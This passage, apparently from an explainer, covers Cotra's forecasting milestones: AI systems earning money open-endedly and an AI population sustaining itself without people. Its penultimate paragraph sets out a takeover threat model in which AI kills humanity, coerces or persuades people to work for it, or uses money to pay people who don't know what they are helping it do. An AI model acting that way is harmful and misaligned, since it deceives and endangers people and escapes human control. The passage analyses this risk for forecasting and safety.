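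The milestone depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to operate a power station through robots, but if people were still doing the job when humanity died out, there might not be enough robots to take over. Cotra considers this dependence useful for forecasting. AI companies and chipmakers will want to automate their work as soon as they can, because automation will be faster and cheaper, and Cotra doubts that regulation or other obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with Cotra about something important.

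Open-ended earning would probably come first, because the AI can rely on people for whatever it can't do. The potter's agent, for example, can pay an electrician to fix the kiln. A self-sufficient population of AIs would have nobody to hire or sell to, so it would have to do everything itself. The agents that Qu and colleagues imagine, which pay for their own computing, would fall in between, since they would still depend on an economy even without an owner.

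The order of the two milestones isn't certain, though. A population of specialized systems might run mines and factories very well without being able to guess which teapots people would buy. Cotra notes that agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which makes them less successful on long, open-ended projects. Improving these abilities would help with both milestones.

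Cotra chose this milestone because it bears on AI takeover. If AI systems killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply, they would soon shut down too. But they could still seize control earlier by persuading or forcing people to work for them, so waiting for the milestone isn't safe. The ability to earn money is weaker evidence about the final stage of this danger, but it could matter sooner, because an agent with money can pay people who don't know what they are helping it do.

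Nobody can test self-sufficiency by removing all the people. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the work and people still do scattered tasks, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. Smaller tests might help, such as checking whether a power station or a chip factory can run for a year without anyone entering it.
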